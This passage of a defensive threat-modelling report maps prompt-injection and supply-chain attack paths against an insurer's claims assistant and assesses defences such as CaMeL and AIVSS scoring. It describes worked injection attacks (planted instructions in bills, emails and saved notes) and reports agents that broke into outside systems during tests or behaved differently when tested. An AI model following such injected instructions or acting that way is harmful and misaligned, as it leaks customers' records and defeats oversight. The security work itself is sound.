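"Use of resources" is a new entry under "aim". It covers attackers like those in *SoK*, who make an agent repeat expensive calls to run up its owner's bill. The same paper separates goals that cause harm, such as theft and fraud, from goals that mainly help an attacker go further, such as gaining privileges or planting a backdoor. Only the first kind belongs under "aim", because the second is a step on an attack path.

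The links to entry and exit points stay in the tables that already hold them. For an actor t, a program can collect two sets:

In(t) = all entry points whose "open to" field contains t

Out(t) = all exit points whose "readable by" field contains t

An attacker needs only an entry point to commit fraud or sabotage, but to steal data they also need an exit point they can read. T4 has both in one connection (entry point E4 and exit point X3).

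For T3, Out(t) depends on whether the mail tool can send to any address, which is not yet known. If it can, T3 could put an instruction in the wiki to send records to a private mailbox. Until someone checks, the insurer should assume it can and list every actor under X1. T5 and T6 may not need the mail tool, because code running on the host could open its own connection to the internet. The register therefore needs another exit point, X4, for the host's outgoing network connections.

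One person can also hold two positions. A claims handler who is insured with the company is both T3 and T2, and can combine the entry and exit points of both. Two people working together can do the same. A program can merge the entry and exit points for any pair of actors, so the team doesn't need a row for each combination.

### Who has attacked AI systems

Some attackers target AI systems, while others use AI to attack something else, such as a company's website. Only attacks on AI systems are evidence that someone uses entry points like the insurer's. Threat reports often cover both kinds together, so the team has to separate them before filling in "observed activity".

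Google's threat analysts publish a regular report on both. It draws on investigations of break-ins by Mandiant, a Google company, as well as on activity in Google's own AI model, Gemini. This edition and news coverage of others describe four kinds of attack on AI systems:

| Attacker | Target | Access used | Nearest actor at the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group known as TeamPCP | AI environments and the software they depend on | Compromised software dependencies | T6 |
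| Private companies and researchers | Gemini, whose reasoning they tried to copy | Ordinary use of the service | T2 |
| Thieves of AI service keys | Open-source tools that handle such keys | Security flaws in the tools | An outsider who can connect to such a tool |
| A suspected North Korean group | Settings of a coding assistant at cryptocurrency companies | Internal code repositories, after tricking staff | T7 |

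The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that, in the TeamPCP case, attackers tried to move from compromised AI software into the wider network, with ransomware and extortion among their aims.

The attempts to copy Gemini involved more than 100,000 prompts, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. The insurer has no language model of its own, so copying is more of a concern for its model provider, but key theft could affect the insurer directly. @IT's *「攻撃者もAIリソースが欲しい」 Googleが暴く9つの最新AI悪用事例* (2026), a Japanese account of Google's February report, describes a black market in stolen keys. The key that the assistant uses to call its language model should therefore have its own row in the asset table.

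The label "state" would have been little help in the last case. According to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*, the group created fake recruiter profiles and lured people to false meeting websites, where they ran malicious scripts. The group then changed settings files in internal repositories so that starting the coding assistant could download a backdoor. The attackers began as outsiders and gained some of a developer's powers. The register's source field should note that this is a second-hand account of Google's November 2026 report.

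Most of these attackers attacked the software around a model. CircleID's *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Are Growing, Google Warns* summarises Google's view in May that leading models are hard to compromise directly, while plugins, connectors and outside tools are increasingly vulnerable. In February, iAfrica's *Google Warns of Rising AI Use by State-Backed Hackers in Late 2025* reported that Google had seen no state-backed groups directly attacking leading models or generative AI products.

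Google sees its own services and its clients' incidents, so it might never learn that someone had misled a small insurer's chatbot. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies also warn that industry reports emphasise misuse of AI platforms over threats specific to agents, and they describe threat intelligence on agents as still evolving. A finding of "None found" should therefore not lower an actor's rating much.

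### How AI changes the skill an attack requires

Reports of attackers using AI as a tool are relevant to the skill and budget field. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported AI-enabled malware in active operations. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a later case in which an attacker who had compromised an organisation's cloud systems used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a credential theft campaign. The campaign compromised thousands of credentials in less than six hours, with the AI managing the search for vulnerable systems and fixing problems along the way.

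Townsend (2026) describes the trend more strongly, reporting Google's warning that AI is giving lesser-resourced attackers nation-state-level reach. In September, however, Google had not seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. By November, Coin Insider reports, Google had found a system that discovered and exploited flaws without human involvement, though its autonomy did not cover every stage of a break-in.

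An attack requires starting access as well as skill, and AI can supply the skill without the access. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first attack code for a previously unknown flaw that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The code bypassed the second step of a login, but the attacker still needed a valid username and password.

AI can also help attackers gain access, as it did when the fake recruiters used AI-generated images. It can help T1 and T2, whose attacks consist mostly of wording. NIST describes a method in which one model writes attacks, a second receives them and a third judges the results, so the attacker needs only query access.

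A threat actor's budget still matters. Google calls the cost of the best models and computing power one of the main barriers for attackers, which helps explain why they steal keys for AI services. Help Net Security reports that one exposed server managed more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including such keys.

The team should therefore reassess skill ratings at least once a year. If an attacker can rent or steal the expertise a path requires, that requirement is a weak reason to rate the path as unlikely. Needing a wiki login is a better reason, provided the logins are hard to steal.

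### The records for T1 to T5

| Field | T1: outsider | T2: customer | T3: employee | T4: conversion server | T5: hub account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting access | Sends email | Uses chat, sends email | Edits wiki pages | Reads and changes converted documents | Replaces the model's files |
| NIST category | Query access, resource control | Query access, resource control | Resource control | Resource control | Model control |
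| Knowledge | None at first | Partial, from replies | Full for handling rules | Partial, from documents | Full for the embedding model |
| Skill and budget | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Aim | Theft, fraud | Fraud, theft | Fraud, sabotage | Theft, fraud | Theft, sabotage |
| Entry points | E2; E1 and E4 through documents; M1 | E1, E2; E4 through documents; M1 | E3, M1 | E4, M1 | E5 |
| Exit points | X1 | X1, X2 | X1, if any address works | X3; X1, if any address works | X4; X1, if any address works |
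| Observed activity | Demonstration: EchoLeak | Real attempts to copy Gemini | None found | Real attack: a mail server that secretly copied emails | Real attacks on similar accounts: Nx, LiteLLM |
| Source | Ravia, first-hand | iAfrica, second-hand | None | Chu, second-hand | OSV and PyPI |

Each skill rating is the lowest level at which the actor could cause serious harm. T1 gets "low" because a plain email may be enough, although some outsiders are highly skilled. T5 gets "medium" because someone has to take over the account and prepare a harmful file. The aims are assumptions, so the insurer shouldn't drop a path just because it fits none of them.

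The observed attacks also differ in how closely they match the insurer's situation. The people who tried to copy Gemini had access similar to T2's but a different goal. The Nx and LiteLLM attackers published software packages, so they fit T6 even better than T5.

### Whether the agent itself is a threat actor

All the actors so far are people. Nccdavid advises counting the language model as a potential threat actor too, as part of a method called Models-As-Threat-Actors. Nccdavid argues that designers can't rely on the model to restrict its own behavior because its output is probabilistic.

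The method also covers models that go wrong without an attacker. In nccdavid's example, a model must stop a factory's machines when it detects danger to life. It might fail to stop them, or stop them constantly for no reason. The factory can keep the model but should add a separate system that checks for known dangerous conditions and can halt the machines by itself.

The Five Eyes guidance describes similar risks in agents. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require restarts. It would be following its instructions literally, with no attacker involved. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during tests and may bypass instructions to reach a goal. They compare a compromised agent to an insider threat because it can use its legitimate access while appearing to work normally.

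In July and August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their own agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. No outside attacker directed the agents, so a list containing only T1 to T7 would have missed these paths. But the incidents are weak evidence of what a claims assistant would do, because the agents were taking part in hacking tests. Anthropic also attributed its cases to misconfigured tests, which suggests the set-up was at fault as much as the agent.

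The opposing view is that an agent is a component with faults. NIST recommends treating models as "untrusted system components" and designing applications to limit the harm from their output. This leads to similar protections without assuming the model has any intent. Nccdavid concedes that such systems don't necessarily require new security practices. The Five Eyes agencies recommend studying how people, models and tools interact, because many failures don't come from any single part.

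Listing the agent as an ordinary actor would also cause practical problems. It has no budget, and its aim may just be a badly worded instruction. If T1 misleads the assistant into sending out customer records, the register would list the same path under both T1 and the assistant. A reader might also blame the assistant and overlook whoever gave it access to every record.

The insurer can keep the assistant as COMP-1 in the components table and allow the value "fault" in the actor field of the path table. A fault path starts at COMP-1 and needs no entry point. For example, if managers told the assistant to settle claims quickly, it might request payments without checking the bills. An email filter would not prevent this, but a narrower permission or a careful human approver could limit the damage.

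## Working out which assets an attacker can reach

The register now lists the actors, their entry points and each component's permissions. To find out which assets each actor can reach, the team joins the rows into a graph, a set of points (nodes) connected by arrows (edges), and follows the arrows from each entry point. This can reveal paths that no single table shows, such as one by which an outsider who can only send email might obtain every customer's record.

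### The graph and the search

The nodes are the entry points, components, assets and exit points that already have rows. Each arrow has one of four meanings. "Can influence" means text or code from one node affects what a component does. "Can read" and "can change" lead from a component to an asset, and "can change" includes using an authority, such as requesting a payment. "Can send to" leads from a component to an exit point.

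For the claims assistant, the team can start with these arrows:

| From | Arrow | To |
|---|---|---|
| E1 (chat), E2 (email) | Can influence | Assistant (COMP-1) |
| E3 (wiki) | Can influence | Wiki retriever (COMP-2) |
| E4 (conversion server's text) | Can influence | Conversion server (COMP-3) |
| COMP-2, COMP-3 | Can influence | COMP-1 |
| COMP-1 | Can influence | Claim notes (COMP-4), which influence COMP-1 in turn |
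| COMP-1 | Can read | Customers' records (A1) |
| COMP-1 | Can change | Payment requests (A2) |
| COMP-1 | Can send to | Email (X1), chat (X2), conversion server (X3) |
| E5 (embedding model's file) | Can influence | Host (COMP-6, a new row) |
| COMP-6 | Can read | Credentials of svc-claims (A3) |
| COMP-6 | Can send to | Outgoing network connections (X4) |

The register already has the fields needed to draw most of these arrows. To draw the arrows between components, the team should add a field such as "passes output to", because the components table doesn't record where a component's output goes.

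The search uses In(t), the entry points open to actor t, and Out(t), the exit points t can read:

```
repeat until nothing new is added:
    for each component c that can read a credential:
        give c every permission of the account it opens

reach(n) = n, plus every node that a chain of
           "can influence" arrows leads to from n

for each actor t:
    for each entry point e in In(t):
        for each component c in reach(e):
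            for each asset a that c can change:
                report misuse: t, e, a
            for each asset a that c can read:
                for each component d in reach(c):
                    for each exit point x that d can send to:
                        if x is in Out(t):
                            report theft: t, e, a, x
```

The first step is there because a credential is an asset that gives access to other assets. Without that step, the search would stop at A3 and miss the customer records reachable through it. To compute reach(n), a program keeps a list of the nodes it has visited and never visits one twice, so it doesn't get stuck in the loop between the assistant and its notes.

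Dehghantanha and Homayoun draw a similar picture in *SoK*, which they call a causal threat graph. Its nodes are stages in the agent's work, and each arrow is labelled with the attacker's technique and what the technique requires. They also mark the places where a defence could break the chain. From the graph they calculate a "privilege-escalation distance":

PED = min dist(u, π)

Here u is any untrusted input, π is any privileged action, and dist is the number of arrows on the shortest route between them. At the insurer, email is two arrows away from a payment request (E2 → COMP-1 → A2), while the wiki is three arrows away. Dehghantanha and Homayoun interpret a larger distance as more barriers, but dist includes arrows where nothing checks the text. The wiki is one arrow farther away because its text passes through the retriever, which doesn't check it. Their graph also has no loops, so it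 can't represent text that is saved to the notes and later read back.

### Misuse needs less than theft

The search applies a different test to each kind of harm. To misuse or corrupt an asset, an attacker needs only a route from an entry point to a component that can change it. To steal an asset, an attacker needs both influence over an agent that can read it and an exit point that the attacker can read.

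*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) made the three conditions for theft widely known: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. It lists more than a dozen products that researchers had attacked by exploiting this combination since April 2023. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could be sent out. In the graph, this means deleting a "can send to" arrow and leaving the other arrows in place.

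Willison warns that vendors can't do this for customers who combine tools themselves. A single tool can also meet all three conditions. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues that anyone can write, read private code, and publish what it found in a proposed code change.

The trifecta is a quick test of a whole system, and the claims assistant fails it. The register also records who can read each exit point. An outsider (T1) can read a reply to their own email but not the documents sent to the conversion server (X3), so closing X3 would do nothing against T1.

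Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until researchers find a reliable defence against prompt injection, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things within a session: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally. If it needs all three, a human or another reliable check must supervise it.

Meta's example is an assistant that manages someone's inbox. Its developers could let it read mail only from trusted senders, block its access to private data, or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The claims assistant has all three properties, and nobody approves its emails, so it breaks the rule.

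In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule because it covers changes of state, whereas his trifecta covers only theft. He also objected, both there and on the forum Hacker News (as simonw, 2025), that Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as safe, when it can do harm even without private data. For example, a forged email could get the insurer's assistant to request a payment even if the assistant couldn't read any customer records. The search therefore reports misuse without looking for private data or an exit point.

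Meta also specifies "within a session", assuming that a new session begins with a fresh context. That isn't true of an assistant that reads its old notes, so the insurer should count the inputs of every earlier session whose notes the assistant can still read.

### Six ways to steal customer records

For a first count, each actor uses only the entry point that its own access provides: email for T1, chat for the customer (T2), the wiki for the employee (T3) and the conversion server for whoever controls it (T4). Six theft paths then pass through the assistant to A1. They are easiest to compare alongside the effects of two possible changes:

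| Path | Now | Email limited to the address on the claim file | Record lookup also limited to the session's customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1-E2-X1 | All records | Closed | Closed |
| T2-E1-X1 | All records | All records | Closed |
| T2-E1-X2 | All records | All records | Closed |
| T3-E3-X1 | All records | Closed | Closed |
| T4-E4-X1 | All records | Closed | Closed |
| T4-E4-X3 | All records | All records | One record per session |

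In the first path, T1 sends an email asking the assistant to look up other customers and include their records in its reply. In the last, T4 adds an instruction to the text of a converted bill for the assistant to submit customer records for conversion as if they were another attachment. The server receives the records over its normal connection, so the destination does not look unusual.

T3-E3-X1 and T4-E4-X1 are in the count because nobody has checked whether the mail tool can write to any address.

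The first change lets the mail tool send only to the address on the claim file. The program has to take that address from the insurer's own records, because T1 could put any address in an email. This closes three paths, since T1, T3 and T4 can't read the customer's mailbox. It doesn't stop T2, whose own address is on the file, or close the other two paths, which don't use email.

The second change lets the lookup tool return only the record of the customer whose claim is open. T2 can then get only their own record, which isn't theft. T4's remaining path stays open because the assistant still has to read one customer's record in each session. If the assistant handles 300 claims with attachments in a day, T4 could collect up to 300 records.

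The second change alone would leave four paths, because T1, T3 and T4 could still have a record emailed to them. It would limit each path to one record per session, and T1 would also have to name a valid claim. The first change reduces the number of paths instead.

The insurer could close the last path by converting every attachment before the assistant starts work and removing the conversion tool from the assistant. T4 would still see the attachments, because the insurer sends them to it on purpose, but the assistant could no longer send T4 anything else.

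The count rises to 18 theft paths across the four actors if each actor uses every entry point listed in its record, including the notes and other people's uploaded documents. The extra paths don't reach any new assets, but they matter when a proposed fix closes an entry point. If the insurer stopped accepting email, a garage's hidden instruction could still arrive through the chat.

### Code on the host bypasses both limits

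The path from the embedding model (E5) doesn't go through the assistant. Suppose whoever controls the hub account (T5) replaces the model with a file that runs code when it loads:

1. The code runs on the host, with the rights of the account that loaded the file.
2. It reads the credentials of svc-claims (A3).
3. It uses them to log in to the customer database, which allows svc-claims to read every record (A1).
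4. It sends the records to T5 over the host's own internet connection (X4).

Neither change from the table stops this. The code doesn't use the mail tool, so the limit on recipients doesn't matter. It doesn't use the lookup tool either, so the database still returns every record. Whoever publishes a malicious package (T6) can take the same route through E6.

The register should therefore note where each limit applies. A limit in the lookup tool's code restricts only those who use the tool. If the database itself enforced the limit, for example by accepting only a short-lived key for one customer's record, stolen svc-claims credentials would be much less useful to an attacker. A separate account for the embedding model, with no permissions or internet access, would remove the arrows to A3 and X4 from this path.

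The second danger of E5, altered weights, doesn't add a separate theft path, because T5 would still need someone to plant an instruction in the wiki.

### What human approval changes

An attacker can reach payment requests (A2) through any of the four entry points that put text into the assistant's context. The attacker doesn't need an exit point, so limiting email doesn't protect A2.

| Entry point | How it could lead to a false request | What the approver could notice |
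|---|---|---|
| E1 | A customer persuades the assistant to skip the repair bill | The bill is missing |
| E2 | An outsider's email gives a new bank account for an existing claim | The account differs from the one in the customer's record |
| E3 | An employee adds a rule that hail claims need no bill | Very little, if the approver looks up the rules in the same wiki |
| E4 | The conversion server raises the amount on a bill | The amount differs from the original bill |

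Human approval adds a step between the payment request and the money. It doesn't remove any of these paths, because A2 is the authority to request a payment and the attacker has already used it. The insurer can show the extra step by making the money a separate asset (A5) and adding the claims handler as a node in front of it. An attacker who wants the money then has to influence the handler too.

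If the assistant writes the handler's summary, a "can influence" arrow leads from the assistant to the handler. Showing the handler the original bill and the customer's stored account number helps with E2 and E4. For E3, the handler would need an approved copy of the rules that wiki editors can't change.

Approval also covers only payments. The six theft paths never pass the handler, because nobody approves a record lookup or an email.

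### Arrows that are easy to miss

The search can follow only the arrows that someone has entered. Architecture diagrams rarely show the arrows created by memory, shared accounts and calls between agents.

**Shared memory.** Only one path is left after both limits if the assistant keeps each customer's notes apart, which the register still lists as unknown. If it doesn't, T2 can get around both limits by having the assistant save an instruction to copy every customer's details into its general notes. The assistant follows the instruction while handling other people's claims, when it is allowed to read their records. T2 later opens the chat and asks what is in the notes. The missing arrow is a "can read" arrow from the assistant to the copies of A1 in the notes.

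Other shared data can cause similar problems. Snyk's *Why Threat Modeling is the Best Defense for AI Agents* (2026) describes a simulation in which two agents edit the same list of access rights. One grants access to documents, and the other withdraws any access that breaks the rules. A contractor requests a confidential report, receives access after about two seconds and loses it less than two seconds later, which is long enough to download the report. A daily export of permissions would never show this access, so the register should also record which components can grant access, even briefly.

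**Shared credentials.** If the insurer ran a second assistant under svc-claims to summarise weather reports, an attacker could reach A1 through the web pages it reads, even though a diagram would show no line between the two assistants. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions are authorised. The database would accept the weather assistant's login because the credential is valid, even though that assistant shouldn't be reading claims. The register should include an arrow for this path unless someone confirms that the second assistant cannot query the database.

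An agent may also acquire a credential during an attack. *SoK* describes an attacker using an agent's messaging tool to trick someone into revealing a login, which a cloud tool then uses. Each tool call can look harmless by itself. If people might reply to the assistant's emails with passwords, the mail tool is a way to obtain credentials as well as an exit point.

**Agents calling agents.** In another of Snyk's examples, one agent queries a customer database and another posts updates on Slack, a workplace chat service. A user asks for a report on the five biggest customers to share on Slack. A coordinating agent picks the public channel as soon as it finds the word "slack", before anyone knows what the report will contain. Names, email addresses and account balances end up in a channel that outsiders can read. Each agent would pass a review of its own permissions. No attacker is involved,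 so the register would list this as a "fault" path.

Attackers may find it easier to influence an agent through another agent. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to make agents with command-line access install malware. Of the 18 models they tested, 17 did so after a direct request and 15 after reading a poisoned document. When another agent passed on the command, all 18 ran it, including models that had refused it from the other sources. These models date from July 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones. They are still a reason not to treat a message from the insurer's own fraud agent as safer than the bills that agent reads.

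### Why the graph assumes that the model passes everything on

A search of the graph can follow any arrow into the assistant and then any arrow out of it. If a wiki page can influence the model and the model can send email, the search finds a path from the wiki to email. This assumes that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, an assumption that *SoK* also recommends.

The graph overstates what an attacker can do in practice. In tests for *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), none of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without extra protection, while 36.1 per cent succeeded against GPT-4.1. The graph contains the same arrows for both models. People may stop taking a long list of paths seriously if most attempts to use them fail.

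However, removing arrows because of such results would be a worse mistake. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score may only reflect the attacks in their test. Willison describes a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere that attacked 12 published defences, adjusting the attacks until they worked. Most of the defences were originally reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. The adjusted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them, and human attackers in a prize competition defeated all 12.

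The graph should show what the permissions allow. If the model passes a test, that belongs in the path's test result, where it can affect the likelihood, but the arrow should stay in the graph.

### When the team can remove an arrow

You can remove an arrow if something outside the model blocks the influence it represents. Narrower permissions do this, and so does information-flow tracking, which records where each piece of data came from and checks where it is going.

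CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, applies this to agents. It splits the work between two models, an idea from Willison. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the process:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no untrusted data, and writes a short program that lists the tool calls.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as an amount.
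3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a rule checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

At the insurer, the program might look up the customer, read the converted bill, extract the amount and file a payment request. A hidden instruction in the bill could change the extracted amount, but it couldn't add a step that sends records out. A rule allowing only the insurer and the customer to read a record would also stop the program from sending it to the conversion server. Together, these measures would justify removing the arrow behind T4-E4-X3.

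They wouldn't justify removing the route from E4 to A2, because a false amount can still end up in a legitimate payment request. The plan may also have branches. If the plan is to request payment when the bill is complete and otherwise to ask for more documents, a forged bill can determine which happens. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "branch steering", where the attacker can choose among the plan's steps but can't add one.

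CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, which doesn't suit a public chat. If the planning model takes T2's message as its instructions, T2 effectively writes the program. For both chat and email, the insurer would have to give the planner a fixed task from its own developers, such as "handle this claim", and treat everything the customer writes as data.

CaMeLoT adds a check before the program runs. It turns the program into a map of possible steps, and a model checker then tests every route through the map for rule violations. A value derived from several sources gets the label of the least trusted one. For example, a program might read a chat channel, have the second model find Bob's address in it and then send a message there. Under a rule that recipients must come from a trusted source, the checker would reject this program because someone in the channel could have planted the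 address. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment of loops can block some safe programs, and the register's graph can similarly include attack routes that wouldn't work in practice.

The tracking can also fail to label some data when a program skips a branch, as *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out about CaMeL. Suppose a program changes a value from 0 to 1 only if a customer has a criminal record. A value of 0 then reveals that the customer has no record, but it isn't labelled because the step that would have added the label never ran. Before removing an arrow, the team should check whether the program makes decisions based on the data it is supposed to protect.

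### Why protecting each agent separately isn't enough

CaMeL protects a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker on Slack. One database record contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent treated the record as untrusted and kept to their plans. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's planning model read the hidden instruction and added the email to its plan.

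They call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted data becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another. They also prove that if a system has more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will allow that data to change the plan of the whole system. The proof assumes that agents can pass any tool's result on to other tools and agents, so it doesn't apply where the message format prevents this.

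Their successor, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and data, which travels separately with its labels. The receiving agent's planning model reads the instruction but can't see the data. The interpreter rejects any message whose instruction contains tool output.

The tests covered five models, with 949 attacks per model for each set-up. On average, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past the individual CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. The tests used no rules about who may read which data, so they show only that attackers couldn't change the plan. Attackers might still have been able to alter a value within it.

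The protection also makes agents less useful. In a separate test of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL on each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. An insurer might accept this loss for payments but not for answering simple questions.

If the insurer adopts such a system, it is safer to mark the arrow as blocked than to delete it from the register. The insurer should also link the arrow to the control, its version and the rules in force. If someone switches the control off or adds an unprotected agent, the arrow will return in the next search.

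### Automated path analysis

Drawing the graph by hand is manageable for one assistant but not for fifty. Invariant Labs (2025), a research division of the security company Snyk, introduced toxic flow analysis, which automates part of the work. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* defines a toxic flow as a path from an attacker's instructions to sensitive data and then to a place where the data can leave, which matches the register's theft path except that it doesn't name an actor.

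The analysis builds a graph of the order in which an agent might use its tools. It labels each tool by how far its output can be trusted, how sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out, then scores the dangerous sequences. Invariant Labs argues that a defender has to consider every combination of tools. The claims assistant's six tools can be combined in 64 ways, counting the empty combination, and each additional tool doubles the number. The register's search doesn't need to list these combinations, because it assumes that any tool's output can affect the next call.

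*Toxic flow analysis for AI* (April 2026), by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, called toxic flow analysis a primary technique for finding unsafe data paths in agents, but Thoughtworks still placed it in its "Assess" category.

Snyk's *Agent Scan* searches a computer's configuration files for agents and MCP servers, connects to the servers and retrieves their tool descriptions. Like Microsoft's map of agents, these files usually don't show who can use an entry point. Scanning is itself risky because the tool runs the commands in the configuration files it checks, so in an interactive scan it asks for permission before starting a local server.

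Other tools start from the source code. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, ran a scanner called TITO on a sample agent with tools to run commands, edit files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. TITO found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats in about three seconds. One path led from a user's message through the model to all of these tools with no permission check.

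Leath and Huang, who built the scanner, don't report how many of its findings were false alarms or how many real paths it missed, and Invariant Labs gives no error rates for toxic flow analysis. Leath and Huang say every agent with tool access they scanned had critical findings. That may well be true, but a warning that appears for every agent doesn't help a team choose which one to fix first. For one moderately complex agent, TITO produced 204 recommendations.

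TITO's comparison mode looks more useful for a register. It can list just the threats that a proposed code change would add. If someone gave the claims assistant a tool for sending text messages, the comparison could show the new exit point before the tool went live. The team would still have to enter who can read the messages and which records the assistant could put in them.

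## Ranking attack paths and testing whether the register is right

The search found six theft paths to customers' records and four ways to reach payment requests. The insurer can't close them all at once, so it has to use estimates to decide which to close first. The paths may also be wrong, because each one depends on rows that someone entered by hand, so the team needs ways to find its own mistakes.

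### Damage potential divided by effort

The attack surface metric that Manadhata and Wing published in 2011 gives more weight to some ways in than to others. The weighting appears in full in an earlier report, Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System’s Attack Surface*. They rejected a plain count of entry points because attackers gain more from a function that controls the whole machine than from one with few rights. Each item contributes this ratio instead:

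contribution = damage potential / effort

For a function, damage potential is the privilege it runs with, and effort is the access an attacker needs to use it. Channels and stored data get similar ratios of damage potential to effort. The metric adds up the ratios for functions, channels and data into three separate totals.

Manadhata and colleagues compared two mail servers, Courier and Cyrus. They scored full administrator privilege as 5 and ordinary user privilege as 3. They scored effort as 1 for functions that anyone can use and 3 for functions behind a login. An administrator-level function therefore contributes 5/1 = 5 if anyone can use it and 5/3, or about 1.7, if it is behind a login.

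| Server | Functions | Channels | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 522.00 | 2.25 | 72.13 |
| Cyrus | 383.60 | 3.25 | 66.50 |

Courier's published total for functions seems to be wrong, since the counts and weights in the report give about 474. Courier scores higher than Cyrus with either total. Someone mainly worried about a takeover of the machine would choose Cyrus, while someone worried about open connections would choose Courier.

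The weights are judgements, so Manadhata and colleagues tested how much they affect the scores. They kept the ranking of the privilege levels and access levels but changed the gaps between the numbers. This change alone reversed the order of two file servers. With a gap of 2 between privilege levels and 17 between access levels, ProFTPD scored 349.7 and Wu-FTPD 444.6. With gaps of 17 and 6, ProFTPD scored 1,785.3 and Wu-FTPD 1,672.1, so ProFTPD looked more exposed.

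The evidence for the ratio is mostly expert opinion. Of 20 experienced Linux administrators, 70 per cent agreed that the ratio indicates how likely attackers are to use something, and 20 per cent disagreed. Privilege and access also matched the severity ratings in 110 Microsoft security bulletins, but those ratings are judgements too. Manadhata and colleagues left the comparison with real attacks to later work. *Attack Surface Score for Software Systems* adds public data on known flaws to the ratio and produces a score between 0 and 1.

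Some of this carries over to the claims assistant. Manadhata and colleagues gave the special account that runs Cyrus a 4 because it can read every user's mail, and the insurer's service account svc-claims can read every customer's record. With their weights, inbound email (E2) would score 4/1 = 4. The chat (E1) and the wiki (E3) would each score 4/3, or about 1.3, even though anyone can get a chat login by buying a policy and a wiki login requires a job at the insurer or a stolen password.

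The ratio also wasn't designed to account for how often an attack on a language model works. Effort covers only the work of getting access, but a model may follow an instruction in one email and ignore the same instruction in the next.

The other problem is that the measure bases damage on the privilege of the function that receives the data. The function that receives the insurer's email may only be able to store messages, but the harm comes from the tools the model calls after reading them. Manadhata and colleagues defined "indirect" entry points, which are functions that get outside data from another function, but they had no tool that could trace them all automatically, and they left these entry points out when measuring the file servers. In an agent, every tool whose arguments the model writes is an indirect entry point, so leaving them out would hide most of the damage.

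### CVSS, AIVSS and expected loss

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. Microsoft and the US database gave EchoLeak conflicting CVSS scores because they disagreed on whether the damage crossed a trust boundary. As OWASP explains, version 4 replaces this question with two sets of ratings, one for harm to the vulnerable system and one for harm to any systems beyond it. Analysts can still disagree about where the vulnerable system ends, but readers can now see which answer they chose.

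CVSS also records whether the attacker needs an account. An outsider's email path (T1-E2-X1) and a customer's chat path (T2-E1-X2) would differ mainly in that field. CVSS doesn't measure how many attackers are likely to try either path, or how often the model would follow their instructions.

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from the CVSS score and raises it for agents. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. An assessor rates ten properties of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1. They include autonomy, access to tools, memory between sessions, and the ability to change its own settings. The calculation then has two steps:

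uplift = (10 − C) × (F / 10) × T

AIVSS = (C + uplift) × M

C is the CVSS score and F is the sum of the ten ratings. T is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. M is 1 for weak protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts an online assistant's goal until the assistant gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1 and the ratings add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. This raises the score from 2.1 ("Low") to 7.1 ("High"). When most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP recommends restricting the agent's tools, memory or autonomy, because repairing the flaw alone would achieve little. The insurer would reach the same conclusion from its permissions table.

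AIVSS is less useful for deciding what to fix first. CVSS rates three of OWASP's ten worked examples critical, three high, three medium and one low, while AIVSS rates seven critical and three high. The identity rating is also a poor fit for the claims assistant. An agent with a fixed service account gets a 0, the best possible rating, and one that can take on different roles gets up to 1. The insurer's assistant would get a 0 for svc-claims, even though all six theft paths use that account. Letting the assistant act for each customer separately could raise the rating, although it would reduce what an attacker can reach.

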